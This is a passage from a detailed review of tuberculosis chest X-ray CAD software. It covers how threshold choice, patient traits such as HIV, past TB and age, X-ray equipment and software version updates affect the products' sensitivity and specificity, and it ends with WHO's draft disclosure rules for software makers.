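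| Place and use | Reference | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity there | Sensitivity at the maker's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries together, clinics | Xpert Ultra and culture | 36 | 74% | Below 90% |
| Tanzania, clinics | Xpert Ultra and culture | Below 36 | 48% | 80% at most |
| South Africa, clinics | Xpert Ultra and culture | Above 36 | 77–81% | 93% at most |
| Viet Nam, clinics | Xpert Ultra and culture | Above 36 | 77–81% | 96% at most |
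| South Africa, communities | Xpert Ultra and culture | 5 | 45% | 62% at 50 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, communities | Xpert | 47–65 | 45–66% | 82–96% |
| Thailand, mostly hospital images | Radiologists | 53 | 94% | 91% at 50, about 85% at 60 |

A default threshold of 50 would suit the Thai images, but in South African communities it misses 38 of every 100 people with TB. Scott and colleagues calculate that if 1% of people have TB, a programme that screens 10,000 would need 1,082 Xpert tests at a threshold of 50, compared with 5,545 at a threshold of 5. A programme that can afford only about 1,000 tests might reasonably choose the higher threshold, but it should know how many cases it would miss.

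Other products' default thresholds involve similar choices. In FIND's pooled screening data, qXR found 72% of cases at one of the two thresholds Qure.ai recommended and 48% at the other. Lunit's software found 93% at the lowest of its three recommended thresholds, with 45% specificity. A buyer who compared products at their default thresholds would be comparing the makers' preferences about missed cases and false alarms as well as the quality of their software.

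### Why the population does not explain every gap

The Thai row is the weakest evidence that populations differ, even though its threshold and specificity are much higher than those in the South African communities, because the reference was different. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand tested the software on 1,012 X-rays, mostly from hospitals, and left out people with HIV. Three specially certified radiologists read each image, and the majority decided whether it showed TB, without using sputum results. CAD4TB's AUC was 0.977, but people whose TB leaves no visible mark on an X-ray could not count as cases in this test, and the software is most likely to miss those people.

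In the rural South African survey, the radiologist judged the lungs normal in 19 of the 99 people with laboratory-confirmed TB. CAD4TB version 5 had an AUC of 0.78 for finding the confirmed cases, compared with 0.96 for finding people who the radiologist thought had TB but who had no laboratory confirmation.

FIND saw both the same effect and its reverse when it judged its screening images against radiologists' readings as well as sputum results. With radiologists as the reference, specificity at 90% sensitivity rose from 34.9% to 64.5% for CAD4TB and from 47.8% to 66.5% for qXR, but fell from 54.5% to 44.3% for INSIGHT CXR. The two comparisons did not cover exactly the same people, because not everyone had a sputum result. Even so, changing the reference shifted the results about as much as changing the country did in the seven-country study, and it changed which product looked best.

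The Ho Chi Minh City row has a milder version of this problem. Codlin and colleagues used Xpert without culture. Culture would probably have added some people with fainter disease, which might have lowered the threshold for 90% sensitivity. The people in their study were also unlike an ordinary screening population: 13% had TB, 62% had at least one of four common symptoms, and a third had had TB before.

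Studies also differ in whom they test. In Scott and colleagues' five studies, 31,704 of the 52,474 people screened negative at the start and were left out of the analysis. Two of the studies collected sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The software most easily clears healthy people with clear lungs, so leaving them out makes specificity look lower than it would be in a screening programme. Suppose a study tests 10,000 people without TB, and the software clears 45% of them. If the software would clear 95% of another 30,000 people without TB whom the study left out, its specificity among all 40,000 is 82.5%, but the study would report 45%. Scott and colleagues cite an analysis of Lesotho's national TB survey, which concluded that such exclusions cause specificity to be severely underestimated. FIND's pooled figures have the same weakness, since five of the six source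 studies tested only people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray.

These exclusions do not explain the low threshold in South African communities. Adding healthy people to a study would not change its threshold for 90% sensitivity. Adding the cases that the studies never tested would probably lower it further, because those people had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray. In the Lesotho analysis, the same version of CAD4TB also needed a low threshold, 9, to reach 90% sensitivity. The difference in thresholds between South African communities (5) and South African clinics (more than 36) is therefore better evidence of a real difference between patients than the difference in specificities is.

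Equipment often differs between countries too. In the seven-country study, the Ugandan site used X-ray film until November 2022, and staff scanned the films into a computer. The site in the Philippines started with an older machine adapted for digital images, while the other five countries had digital machines throughout. The sensitivity of qXR and INSIGHT CXR was lower in Uganda, which may be due to the scanned films as much as to the patients. FIND's pooled analysis ran CAD4TB without first checking it on each X-ray system. The software's maker advised doing this with about 200 images per system, but the source studies had too few images.

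The thresholds are uncertain because each one depends on the few people with TB who have the lowest scores. In Ho Chi Minh City, only six people with TB scored below 46.7. If three or four of them had not come for screening, the threshold for the same sensitivity would have been different. Most of these studies also chose and tested their thresholds on the same people, so a programme that copied one would probably get somewhat worse results. The Thai report warns against using its best-fitting threshold of 46 in clinics without calibration.

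## How much do HIV, age and past tuberculosis matter?

HIV, older age and past TB come up often in evaluations of TB software. HIV can make the disease fainter on an X-ray, while older age and past TB both tend to go with scarred lungs. A separate threshold for one of these groups can correct a threshold error, but not a ranking error.

Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB Artificial Intelligence Technology in TB Screening Programmes*, give figures that help to tell these two problems apart. They ran CAD4TB version 7 on X-rays from 6,524 people in Lesotho and South Africa, 288 of whom had TB. Most of the X-rays came from Lesotho's national TB survey, and the rest came from the clinics that Bosman and colleagues studied. For each group, the team worked out two thresholds, one that finds 90% of cases and one that clears 70% of people without TB, which together are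 WHO's older minimum target for a triage test.

| Group | People with TB | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without HIV | 143 | 0.86 | 9 | 25 |
| With HIV | 122 | 0.87 | 29 | 29 |
| No past TB | 230 | 0.89 | 16 | 21 |
| Past TB | 58 | 0.76 | 38 | 61 |
| Aged 15–34 | 78 | 0.92 | 19 | 12 |
| Aged 35–59 | 122 | 0.88 | 22 | 26 |
| Aged 60 and over | 88 | 0.79 | 19 | 38 |

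The software can meet both targets in a group only if a single threshold gives at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. No threshold does this among people with past TB, because finding 90% of cases requires a threshold of 38 or lower, while clearing 70% of those without current TB requires 61 or higher. Among people under 60 who had never had TB, the software met both targets.

In one study, the AUC fell sharply with age and past TB, but not with HIV. HIV did matter in the seven-country study, where Worodria and colleagues found that separate thresholds reduced the differences between groups, except for people with HIV, people with past TB and people aged 50 and over.

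### HIV

Some of the most recognisable signs of TB on an X-ray come from the body's immune response. *The Effect of Low CD4+ Lymphocyte Count on the Radiographic Patterns*, a study of Nigerian patients, explains that cavities, the holes that TB can open in the lung, need a working immune system to form. Doctors judge how far HIV has damaged the immune system by the CD4 count, the number of one type of white blood cell in a cubic millimetre of blood. When the count is above 200, TB usually looks much as it does in adults without HIV. At lower counts, the X-ray more often shows swollen lymph nodes, disease low in the lungs or a scatter of tiny spots, according to *Imaging lung manifestations of HIV/AIDS*. *Integrated therapy for HIV and tuberculosis* reports that 14–22% of people with both HIV and TB have X-rays that look normal.

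People with HIV therefore include both those whose TB looks typical on an X-ray and those whose TB is almost invisible on one. Two studies with different shares of each could get different results from the same software.

*Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test* (Tavaziva and colleagues, 2022) pooled X-rays from four studies of people who had sought care for TB symptoms. Of the 3,727 people, 621 had HIV and 645 had TB. The researchers ran three products on all the X-rays, using one threshold per product, and adjusted for other differences between patients. CAD4TB version 6 had a sensitivity 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV than in people without it (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 21.1 points lower). The gap for qXR version 2 was also 13.4 points (6.6 to 21.5). For Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, sensitivity was 2.2 points higher in people with HIV (3.6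 points lower to 6.3 points higher).

All three products scored the same X-rays, and the interval for INSIGHT CXR does not overlap with the other two, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast. But equal sensitivity does not prove that INSIGHT CXR ranks people with HIV equally well. A product could keep its sensitivity by giving higher scores to everyone with HIV, which would also cause more false alarms. INSIGHT CXR also did worse on faint disease. For all three products, sensitivity was 12 to 17 points lower in people with too few bacteria to see under a microscope than in people whose bacteria were visible, and INSIGHT CXR had the largest drop.

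In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024), Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues tested newer versions and more brands of the software. They used X-rays of 258 people with confirmed TB and a random sample of 516 people without it, all from South Africa's 2017–2019 national survey. Of the 12 products, INSIGHT CXR and Nexus CXR had the highest AUCs, about 0.90, while CAD4TB version 7 ranked in the middle. All 12 had a lower AUC in people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

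The 12 products agreed, but they all scored the same X-rays, so a few unusual patients could have affected every result. The study was also too small to rule out a large gap in sensitivity between people with and without HIV. Only 65 of the people with TB were known to have HIV, and 150 were known not to have it. With groups this size and sensitivity near 90%, the difference is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. HIV status was unknown for 19% of the whole sample. Because the team was comparing 12 products, it also set a very strict standard for calling a difference statistically significant.

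Scott and colleagues, whose South African community data included 141 people with both HIV and TB, did find a significant gap. CAD4TB version 7 had an AUC of 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in people without it. The two studies share some researchers and probably some participants, so the larger study may have measured a difference that the smaller one could not confirm.

Qin and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of CAD4TB, including *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program* (Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues, 2014), found significantly worse performance in people with HIV. They suggest that version 7 may show no significant gap because the software has improved. Scott and colleagues found a gap in that same version, which weakens this explanation. Earlier versions did not always show a gap either. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography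 reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) found that HIV did not affect version 5 in a rural South African survey, although that finding is based on only 99 people with TB.

Nzimande and colleagues may have found no gap in accuracy between people with and without HIV because their data combined clinic patients with people from the Lesotho survey. Nearly half of the clinic patients had HIV, compared with roughly a quarter of the people surveyed. The people with HIV were therefore more likely to be clinic patients with symptoms, whose TB tends to be easier to see. This could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by HIV, and could also explain why the threshold for 90% sensitivity was higher in people with HIV (29) than in people without it (9), when fainter disease should have made it lower.

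In Lusaka, Zambia, HIV made only a small difference to the software's accuracy. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, tested InferRead DR Chest on X-rays from 1,890 people, 37% of whom had HIV and 92% of whom had symptoms. The overall AUC was 0.81. A threshold of 0.12 gave 90.3% sensitivity but only 39.2% specificity, so the software flagged about two-thirds of the people. HIV explains little of the low specificity, which was 36.6% in people with HIV and 40.2% in people without it. Sensitivity was 88.9% in people with HIV and 91.5% in people without it. The AUC in people with HIV was 0.77, a drop that could be due to chance.

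HIV probably lowers the AUC of at least some products, particularly in community screening. The evidence does not support a general rule about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The best-known figures, the 13-point losses, come from versions that the makers have since replaced, and they did not apply to all three products.

### Past tuberculosis

Treatment can cure TB but leave the lung scarred. Kagujje and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Digital Chest X-ray Reading Technologies for Triage* that the scars distort the lung's shape and texture, which are the features the software analyses. Symptoms do not reliably distinguish old damage from new disease either. *Clinical and radiographic characteristics of presumptive tuberculosis patients previously treated for tuberculosis*, another Zambian study, describes people with respiratory symptoms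 but no evidence of current TB, many of whom probably had lasting lung damage.

Kagujje and colleagues tested CAD4TB version 7 and qXR version 3 on 1,884 people with symptoms, 452 of whom had had TB before. For each product, they used the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity in the whole group. The table adds InferRead's results from Somwe and colleagues. Both studies used data from a Zambian case-finding project and had almost the same number of participants, so they probably cover largely the same people.

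| Product | Sensitivity, no past TB | Sensitivity, past TB | Specificity, no past TB | Specificity, past TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB version 7 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 60.3% | 24.0% |
| qXR version 3 | 89.7% | 94.6% | 61.8% | 22.2% |
| InferRead | 90.0% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 18.9% |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but specificity falls by more than half. We would expect this if scars raise the scores of people without TB.

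Among the 452 people with past TB, about 56 had active disease. From the published percentages, CAD4TB would flag about 351 people and find 50 of the 56, using 22% fewer laboratory tests than testing everyone. Among people without past TB, it would use 52% fewer. About 6% of the people it cleared in the group with past TB had active disease, compared with 3% in the group without. For a clinic seeing people who have both symptoms and past TB, it may be simpler to skip the software and test them all, which would take about eight tests per case.

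Raising the threshold for people who have had TB helps a little. In Qin and colleagues' study, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 to find 90% of cases in this group, compared with 0.14 in people who had never had TB, so using 0.14 for everyone would cause extra false alarms among people with past TB. But even with separate thresholds, specificity was 33.0% in people with past TB and 66.2% in those without. Nzimande and colleagues also found a lower AUC in people with past TB (0.76 against 0.89) and a need for a higher threshold (38 against 16). In Scott and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.77 in people with past TB and 0.84 in others, and Codlin and colleagues found that most of their 12 products did significantly worse in people with past TB.

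Past TB thus causes both a threshold error and a ranking error, and the ranking error is the larger problem. The evidence on past TB is more consistent than the evidence on HIV, but the exact thresholds are still uncertain because only 58 people in Nzimande and colleagues' study had both past and current TB.

Much of the difficulty lies in the X-ray itself, because human readers make the same mistake as the software. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* (Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues, 2022) studied 61,848 participants in Kenya's national survey. Clinical officers with a week's intensive training in reading chest X-rays had an estimated specificity of 89.2% overall, but 54.1% among people who had been treated for TB. CAD4TB version 6 also had its lowest specificity among previously treated people and older people. Only 14.5% of participants had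 a sputum test, so these figures rely on a statistical model to estimate how much TB there was among the rest.

Setting a very high threshold for everyone with past TB would be risky. In Kenya, previously treated people made up 3.4% of participants but 27% of confirmed cases (81 of 298). This is partly due to the survey's design, because their abnormal X-rays made them more likely to get a sputum test. But among those tested, 7.3% of previously treated people had TB, compared with 2.8% of the others. For a programme that tests anyone with at least a 2% chance of TB, their higher risk is a reason to lower the threshold, while their lung scars are a reason to raise it. The balance varies by place. In Lusaka, 12.4% of people with past TB had the disease, compared with 16.9% of the others.

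### Age

Older people have had more time to collect lung scars from TB and other illnesses. In Nzimande and colleagues' data, the threshold for 90% sensitivity was 19 both for people under 35 and for people aged 60 and over. The threshold for 70% specificity was 12 for the younger group and 38 for the older group. The lowest-scoring TB cases had similar scores in both groups, but older people without TB scored much higher than younger people without it. A programme that wants to find 90% of cases would therefore gain nothing from a separate threshold for older people.

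AUC was lower in older people in most of the studies. Scott and colleagues found an AUC of 0.76 in people over 55 and 0.85 in younger people. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, 11 of the 12 products did better in people aged 15–34 than in those aged 55 and over, and the exception, RADIFY, had the lowest accuracy of the 12. Scars may not fully explain the difference, because sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was also lower in people over 55, so some older people with TB were getting lower scores than younger people with TB.

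The Zambian evidence that InferRead performs worse in older people is weaker than Somwe and colleagues suggest. They describe the difference between older and younger people as significant, but the study's own test across age groups found no significant difference (p = 0.35). The AUC was 0.85 for people aged 25–34 and 0.74 for those aged 55 and over, but the older group included only 19 people with TB. One participant in five had no recorded age, and whether age was missing was related to the software's score. The fall in specificity from 60.5% at ages 15–24 to 34.3% at 55 and over is more convincing.

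A screening project in a Chinese county X-rayed people aged 65 and over in three successive years. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* reports that JF CXR-1, a Chinese product, flagged 16,129 of the 129,776 X-rays when researchers ran it afterwards, while radiologists had flagged 1,579. Health services recorded 101 confirmed cases over the three years, of which the software had flagged 84 and the radiologists 46. The software would have added about 380 flagged X-rays for each additional case. Without a younger comparison group, it is unclear how much of this extra workload was due to age. Some cases may also have gone undiagnosed.

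In the same project, the median score among people who developed TB peaked in the year of diagnosis. An old scar should give much the same score each year, so a rise from a person's earlier score might be more informative than a single high score. This idea would need to be tested separately, and it could only work where people return for screening.

Each of these comparisons covers only one trait, but older people are also more likely to have had TB. Part of the age effect is therefore probably the past-TB effect counted again, as Qin and colleagues also suggest. Age is much easier to use than HIV status because a programme can record it for almost everyone, whereas 49% of participants in the Kenyan survey had no HIV status on record. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues tested thresholds that varied with age and sex. Tavaziva and colleagues recommend separate thresholds by HIV status and by whether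 bacteria are visible in a sputum smear, but a programme using X-rays to decide who should give sputum does not yet have the smear result.

### How the mix of patients changes the totals

A product's overall sensitivity can fall from one place to another even if it works equally well for each type of patient in both. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in people without HIV and 76.6% in people with it, which is the 13.4-point gap that Tavaziva and colleagues found. If a tenth of the people with TB have HIV, overall sensitivity is

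0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 76.6% = 88.7%.

If six-tenths have HIV, it is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 76.6% = 82.0%.

Out of 1,000 people with TB, the software misses 113 at the first location and 180 at the second. The relevant HIV rate is the one among people with TB, which is usually higher than the rate in the whole population. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 25% of people with TB had HIV, compared with 15% of people without TB.

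The second programme could lower its threshold for everyone until overall sensitivity reached the 90% target. It might then find, say, 96% of cases in people without HIV but only 86% in people with it. The programme would notice the shortfall in people with HIV only if it calculated sensitivity separately for each group.

Past TB affects specificity in the same way. Based on Kagujje and colleagues' figures for CAD4TB, overall specificity would be 59% if 3.4% of the people without TB have had it before, as among the Kenyan survey's participants, and 51% if a quarter have, as in Lusaka. With Lusaka's share of past TB, the same software at the same threshold would raise nearly 800 more false alarms for every 10,000 people without TB.

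These effects are large enough to matter to a programme, but too small to explain the biggest differences between places. Qin and colleagues took thresholds at which the software had found more than 95% of cases in Codlin and colleagues' study in Ho Chi Minh City, and applied them to their South African X-rays using the same software versions. Sensitivity was 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB, which are losses of at least 12, 19 and 29 points. HIV could explain some of the loss, since fewer than 1% of the people in the Vietnamese study had it. But if a quarter of the South Africans with TB had HIV and sensitivity was 13.4 points lower in them, overall sensitivity would fall by only 3.4 points.

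Age would predict the opposite difference between the two studies, since 72% of the people in the Vietnamese study were 55 or older, compared with 40% in the South African one. A more likely cause is how advanced the disease was. In South Africa, 57% of the people with TB had reported no symptoms, and in Tavaziva and colleagues' analysis all three products missed more cases when the sputum contained few bacteria. A programme that matched its patients to a published study by HIV, age and past TB could still choose a badly wrong threshold if that study's patients had more advanced disease.

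### Children under 15

WHO's recommendation leaves out children under 15, and the little evidence available supports that decision. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* tested CAD4TB version 7.1 on 179 patients aged 0–14 at a Brazilian children's hospital. Only 25 of them had laboratory-confirmed TB. At a threshold of about 54, the software found 13 of the 25 (52% sensitivity), with 86.3% specificity. Its AUC against laboratory results was 0.71, so a lower threshold would have found more of the children with TB but also flagged many more without it.

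In South Africa, *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* tested the adult version of CAD4TB on children under 13 and found an AUC of 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. Retraining the software on 445 children's X-rays raised the AUC to 0.72. The final test used only 80 X-rays, and a panel of expert readers decided which ones showed TB. The higher AUC therefore means that the software agreed more closely with the experts. The study did not measure how many laboratory-confirmed cases the retrained software would find.

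## Do the X-ray machine and the software version change the scores?

A programme's scores can shift when it buys a new X-ray machine or the company releases a new version of the software, even if the same kinds of people keep coming. Researchers can easily test a new version by running stored X-rays through it again. To test a new machine properly, they have to X-ray the same people twice, and few have done so. There is therefore much less evidence on machines than on versions or patients.

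### How equipment alters an image

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest, and a detector on the other side records how much gets through. A higher tube voltage makes the beam more penetrating, which reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue. A weaker exposure gives the detector less to measure, so the image is grainier. If the tube is close to the person, the parts of the chest furthest from the detector look larger. Detectors also differ in how much fine detail they record.

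The machine's software then adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and smooths out noise, and each manufacturer does this differently. A doctor can usually ignore small differences like these, but a neural network computes its score from the pixel values. It may therefore give different scores to images of the same chest from two machines, especially if its training data included few images from one of them.

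Portable machines are the main worry because they are much less powerful than fixed hospital machines. The Fujifilm Xair weighs 3.5 kg, runs on a battery and puts out 450 watts, while fixed machines usually put out tens of kilowatts. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*, a 2023 review, concludes that portable machines still give good images, although they can X-ray fewer people in a day.

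### The same people on two machines

Vo, Codlin and colleagues (2021), in *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding*, tested the Xair in Viet Nam. At the National Lung Hospital in Hanoi, a radiographer X-rayed each person on a fixed machine and then immediately on the portable one. Three radiologists rated the portable images slightly lower, at 3.71 out of 5 against 3.99. But across 157 pairs of images, qXR version 3 gave the same average score, 0.48, for both machines.

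The team repeated the test at a community screening event in a mountain district, this time comparing the Xair with a larger machine that needs mains power. Across 108 pairs, the average scores were 0.21 and 0.20. Both machines used the same Fujifilm detector there, so this comparison tested only the X-ray tube.

These results are reassuring, but equal averages do not show that each person got the same score twice. If the portable machine raised half the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, the average would stay the same, but some people near the threshold would get a different result. The study also covers only one portable machine and one version of one product.

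### Different people on different machines

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because each machine X-rayed different people. Nzimande and colleagues also compared five X-ray systems. In the table, the two "90%" columns give the threshold that finds 90% of cases, and the last column gives the threshold that clears 70% of people without TB.

| X-ray system | People X-rayed | People with TB | CAD4TB version 6, 90% | CAD4TB version 7, 90% | CAD4TB version 7, 70% |
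|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Light (portable), Lesotho clinics | 678 | 69 | 53 | 28 | 35 |
| Fujifilm FDR Smart, South African clinics | 542 | 65 | 51 | 29 | 21 |
| Innomed 1, Lesotho survey | 1,890 | 48 | 54 | 7 | 21 |
| Innomed 2, Lesotho survey | 2,525 | 89 | 52 | 26 | 27 |
| Sedecal Dragon, Lesotho survey | 889 | 17 | 53 | 39 | 33 |

For version 7, the threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 across machines. This range may overstate the effect of equipment, because the two extreme values came from the two machines with the fewest cases. With 17 cases, the threshold depends on the two people with the lowest scores, and with 48 cases it depends on about five. The three machines with at least 65 cases had thresholds between 26 and 29, even though they came from different makers and one was portable.

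The threshold for 70% specificity is more reliable because it depends on hundreds or thousands of people without TB. It ranges from 21 to 35, which is probably too wide a range to be due to chance. But the patients also differed from machine to machine. The Fujifilm machine X-rayed all the South African patients and nobody in Lesotho, so the effects of country and machine are hard to separate, according to the study. Even within the Lesotho survey, where the threshold ranged from 21 to 33, each machine X-rayed different people, who may have differed in age or lung scarring.

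Version 6 appears steadier, with thresholds for 90% sensitivity between 51 and 54, partly because its scores are closer together. Half of the people without TB scored between 45 and 59 on version 6, compared with 3 to 31 on version 7. Raising the version 6 threshold from 52 to 58 increased specificity from about 55% to 70%, so a three-point gap matters more than it seems.

The machine could also affect how well the software ranks people. Version 7 had an AUC of 0.91 on the Fujifilm machine and 0.83 on the first Innomed machine, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

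In Ho Chi Minh City, Codlin and colleagues compared two X-ray systems in their study of 12 products. They looked closely at the seven best products, whose makers all said their software worked with any X-ray system. OXIPIT's product had an AUC of 0.77 on one system and 0.65 on the other, and DeepTek's had 0.81 and 0.72. Both differences were statistically significant. INSIGHT CXR's AUCs were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

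The patients clearly differed here too, since 6% of the people X-rayed on one system had TB, compared with 19% on the other. The products all read the same images, so part of the contrast must come from the products themselves, but the study cannot show whether some did worse because of the machine or because of the patients.

Some clinics have only a printed X-ray film, which a health worker could photograph with a phone. Most of the software was trained on digital files, and a photo can add glare, tilt and compression. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, Ridhi, Robert and colleagues (2024) compared qXR's output on digital files with its output on phone photos of the films. Some of the researchers work for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

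The best evidence that an X-ray machine can shift scores still comes from breast screening, where the Swiss study found that the same threshold gave very different sensitivity on different makes of machine. TB programmes should take this possibility seriously, but they shouldn't assume that every new machine needs a new threshold. A programme that buys a second type of machine could X-ray some volunteers on both, as Vo and colleagues did, and count how many people cross the threshold on each. It could detect a shift in the scores without knowing who has TB, but it would need laboratory results to measure any change in sensitivity.

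### Two versions on the same X-rays

When two versions read the same X-rays, differences between patients or machines cannot explain a change in the scores. Nzimande and colleagues ran CAD4TB version 6, released in 2018, and version 7, released in 2021, on all of their X-rays. Version 7 performed better, with an AUC of 0.865 compared with 0.833 for version 6. At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from 54% to 65%, which means 11 fewer false alarms for every 100 people without TB. The AUC improved most among people with past TB, from 0.68 to 0.76, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 among the others.

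The threshold for 90% sensitivity fell from 52 to 21. That drop of 31 points is about as large as the gap between South African clinics and South African communities described earlier. A quarter of the people with TB scored below about 42 on version 7, so a programme that updated its software and kept the threshold at 52 would miss more than a quarter of its cases instead of a tenth. (The study prints a median of 27 beside that quartile, which cannot be right, so the figure of 42 needs some caution.)

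A better model can miss more cases if the threshold stays the same, as the example with fifteen invented scores shows. With the original software, a threshold of 40 found four of the five people with TB and required seven tests. Suppose a new version gives those five people scores of 70, 62, 45, 38 and 30, and everyone else a score below 30. It ranks people perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but at a threshold of 40 it finds only three of the five cases. If the programme lowers the threshold to 30, it finds all five with five tests.

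The scoring scale can change between software versions because developers retrain the model on new data or change the final step that turns its output into a score. A new version can rank X-rays better without keeping the old scale.

Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for programmes, has a table of preliminary results for the same two versions of CAD4TB. It shows sensitivity and the share of Xpert tests that a programme would save compared with testing everyone:

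| Threshold | Version 6 sensitivity | Version 6 tests saved | Version 7 sensitivity | Version 7 tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 ranks people better than version 6. At a threshold of 60, it saves 55% of tests and finds 88% of cases. Version 6 saves the same share of tests at a threshold of 70, but finds 80% of cases. A programme that updates without changing its threshold may miss more cases or fewer, depending on the threshold. Misses would rise from three cases in 100 to ten at a threshold of 50, but fall from 20 to 15 at a threshold of 70.

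### Three versions in rural South Africa

The direction of the change can also reverse from one update to the next. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran versions 5, 6 and 7 on X-rays from 9,912 people in the rural South African survey discussed earlier. They worked out what would happen if a programme used a threshold of 40 throughout:

| CAD4TB version | Cases missed, out of 99 | Share of participants sent for a test | Threshold that matches the radiologist's sensitivity |
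|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 11 | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 33 | 10.3% | 20 |

The first update would have found nine more cases but greatly increased the number of tests. The second would have cut tests by more than three-quarters but tripled the number of missed cases. A programme that expected too many tests again after the second update would have been wrong, and its laboratory might have welcomed the lighter workload.

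The new versions brought little improvement here to make up for the disruption. The AUCs were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, and the differences were not statistically significant. At thresholds that matched the radiologist's sensitivity of about 81%, version 7 would have sent 33.5% of participants for a test, compared with 23.7% for version 6. These results conflict with the clear gain that Nzimande and colleagues found, but this study's 99 cases are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

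The survey used version 5 to help decide who gave sputum, so the data leave out any cases among people without symptoms who scored 25 or lower on that version. This could make version 5 look better than it was. The missing cases do not explain the large shift in scores between versions 6 and 7, which appears among all 9,912 people.

Fehr and colleagues did not know whether other products would behave the same way. Codlin, Vo and colleagues have since found a similar problem with INSIGHT CXR, but in the opposite direction (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). They ran versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive Xpert Ultra result. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

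| INSIGHT CXR version | Threshold | Cases found, out of 280 | Specificity | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.0.0 | 0.217 | 253 | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| 3.9.0.1, old threshold | 0.217 | 270 | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9.0.1, new threshold | 0.480 | 253 | 43.2% | 1,633 |

With the old threshold, the new version found 17 more cases but needed 570 more tests, or about 34 for each extra case. The old version needed about six tests per case overall. A programme with plenty of tests might choose to find those extra cases, but it should do so deliberately. A radiologist had already judged most people's X-rays in this sample abnormal, so a smaller share of people would need a test in ordinary screening.

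The new version had a higher AUC, 0.78 compared with 0.76. But the gain came mainly at thresholds where the software finds between 25% and 75% of cases, and few programmes would accept missing so many. At 90% sensitivity, the two versions performed about equally well once the threshold had been adjusted. A company could therefore report a significant improvement that makes no difference to a programme's results.

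Scores can also differ between studies of the same software version. In Codlin and colleagues' earlier study of 12 products, INSIGHT CXR version 3.1.0.0 found 82.0% of cases with 65.1% specificity at a threshold of 20.7 out of 100. In the later study, it found 90.4% of cases with 45.8% specificity at almost the same threshold. Both studies took place in Ho Chi Minh City, but they included different people, and the later one added a third make of X-ray machine. A programme that copies a threshold from a study of the same version in the same city may still get different results.

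### What software makers have to disclose

Makers of TB laboratory tests usually rename an improved test, as when Xpert became Xpert Ultra. Codlin and colleagues point out that CAD software keeps its brand name from one version to the next. An update may require a new threshold if it changes the model, but may not if it only makes the software faster. According to Fehr and colleagues, users often cannot tell which kind of update they have received because companies have treated the details as proprietary.

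Many programmes cannot easily respond to these changes. Stop TB Partnership notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a programme has to contact the company. *Scanned*, a 2025 paper on global investment in CAD and portable X-ray machines, reports that many users do not know the threshold can be changed.

Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make companies explain what has changed and tell users how to adapt. They also want WHO and regulators to check the performance of successive versions as a condition of authorisation.

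WHO has proposed some rules of this kind. In February 2024 it drafted a technical specification for prequalification, its process for checking that a medical product is safe and performs as it should. For software updates, the draft by WHO (2024) would require a company to:

- keep a dated history of versions, with a description of each change and an assessment of how any difference between the tested and released versions could affect safety and effectiveness;
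- test the version it releases, or justify relying on tests of another one;
- update its risk assessment and usability study with each new generation of the product;
- give users any information they need for safe use and good performance after a version change.

The last requirement comes closest to what programmes need, but it does not mention thresholds. A company could arguably meet it without telling users how many cases the new version would miss at their old threshold. Elsewhere, the draft asks companies to recommend a threshold and to state whether different populations or countries need different ones.

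The draft also refers companies to a 2023 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration for "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a company sets out in advance how it intends to change a model and test the changes. This could let regulators ask for a comparison at the old threshold before an update reaches users.

The draft calls for enough test images from different types of imaging equipment to measure performance on each, and for instructions that list the compatible machines. The software should also warn users about poor-quality images. It may accept only images in DICOM, the standard medical format, from fully digital machines. This rules out scanned films and phone photos, which would exclude some of the clinics with the oldest equipment.

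WHO does not appear to have published a final version of the specification by early December 2026, so these remain proposals.

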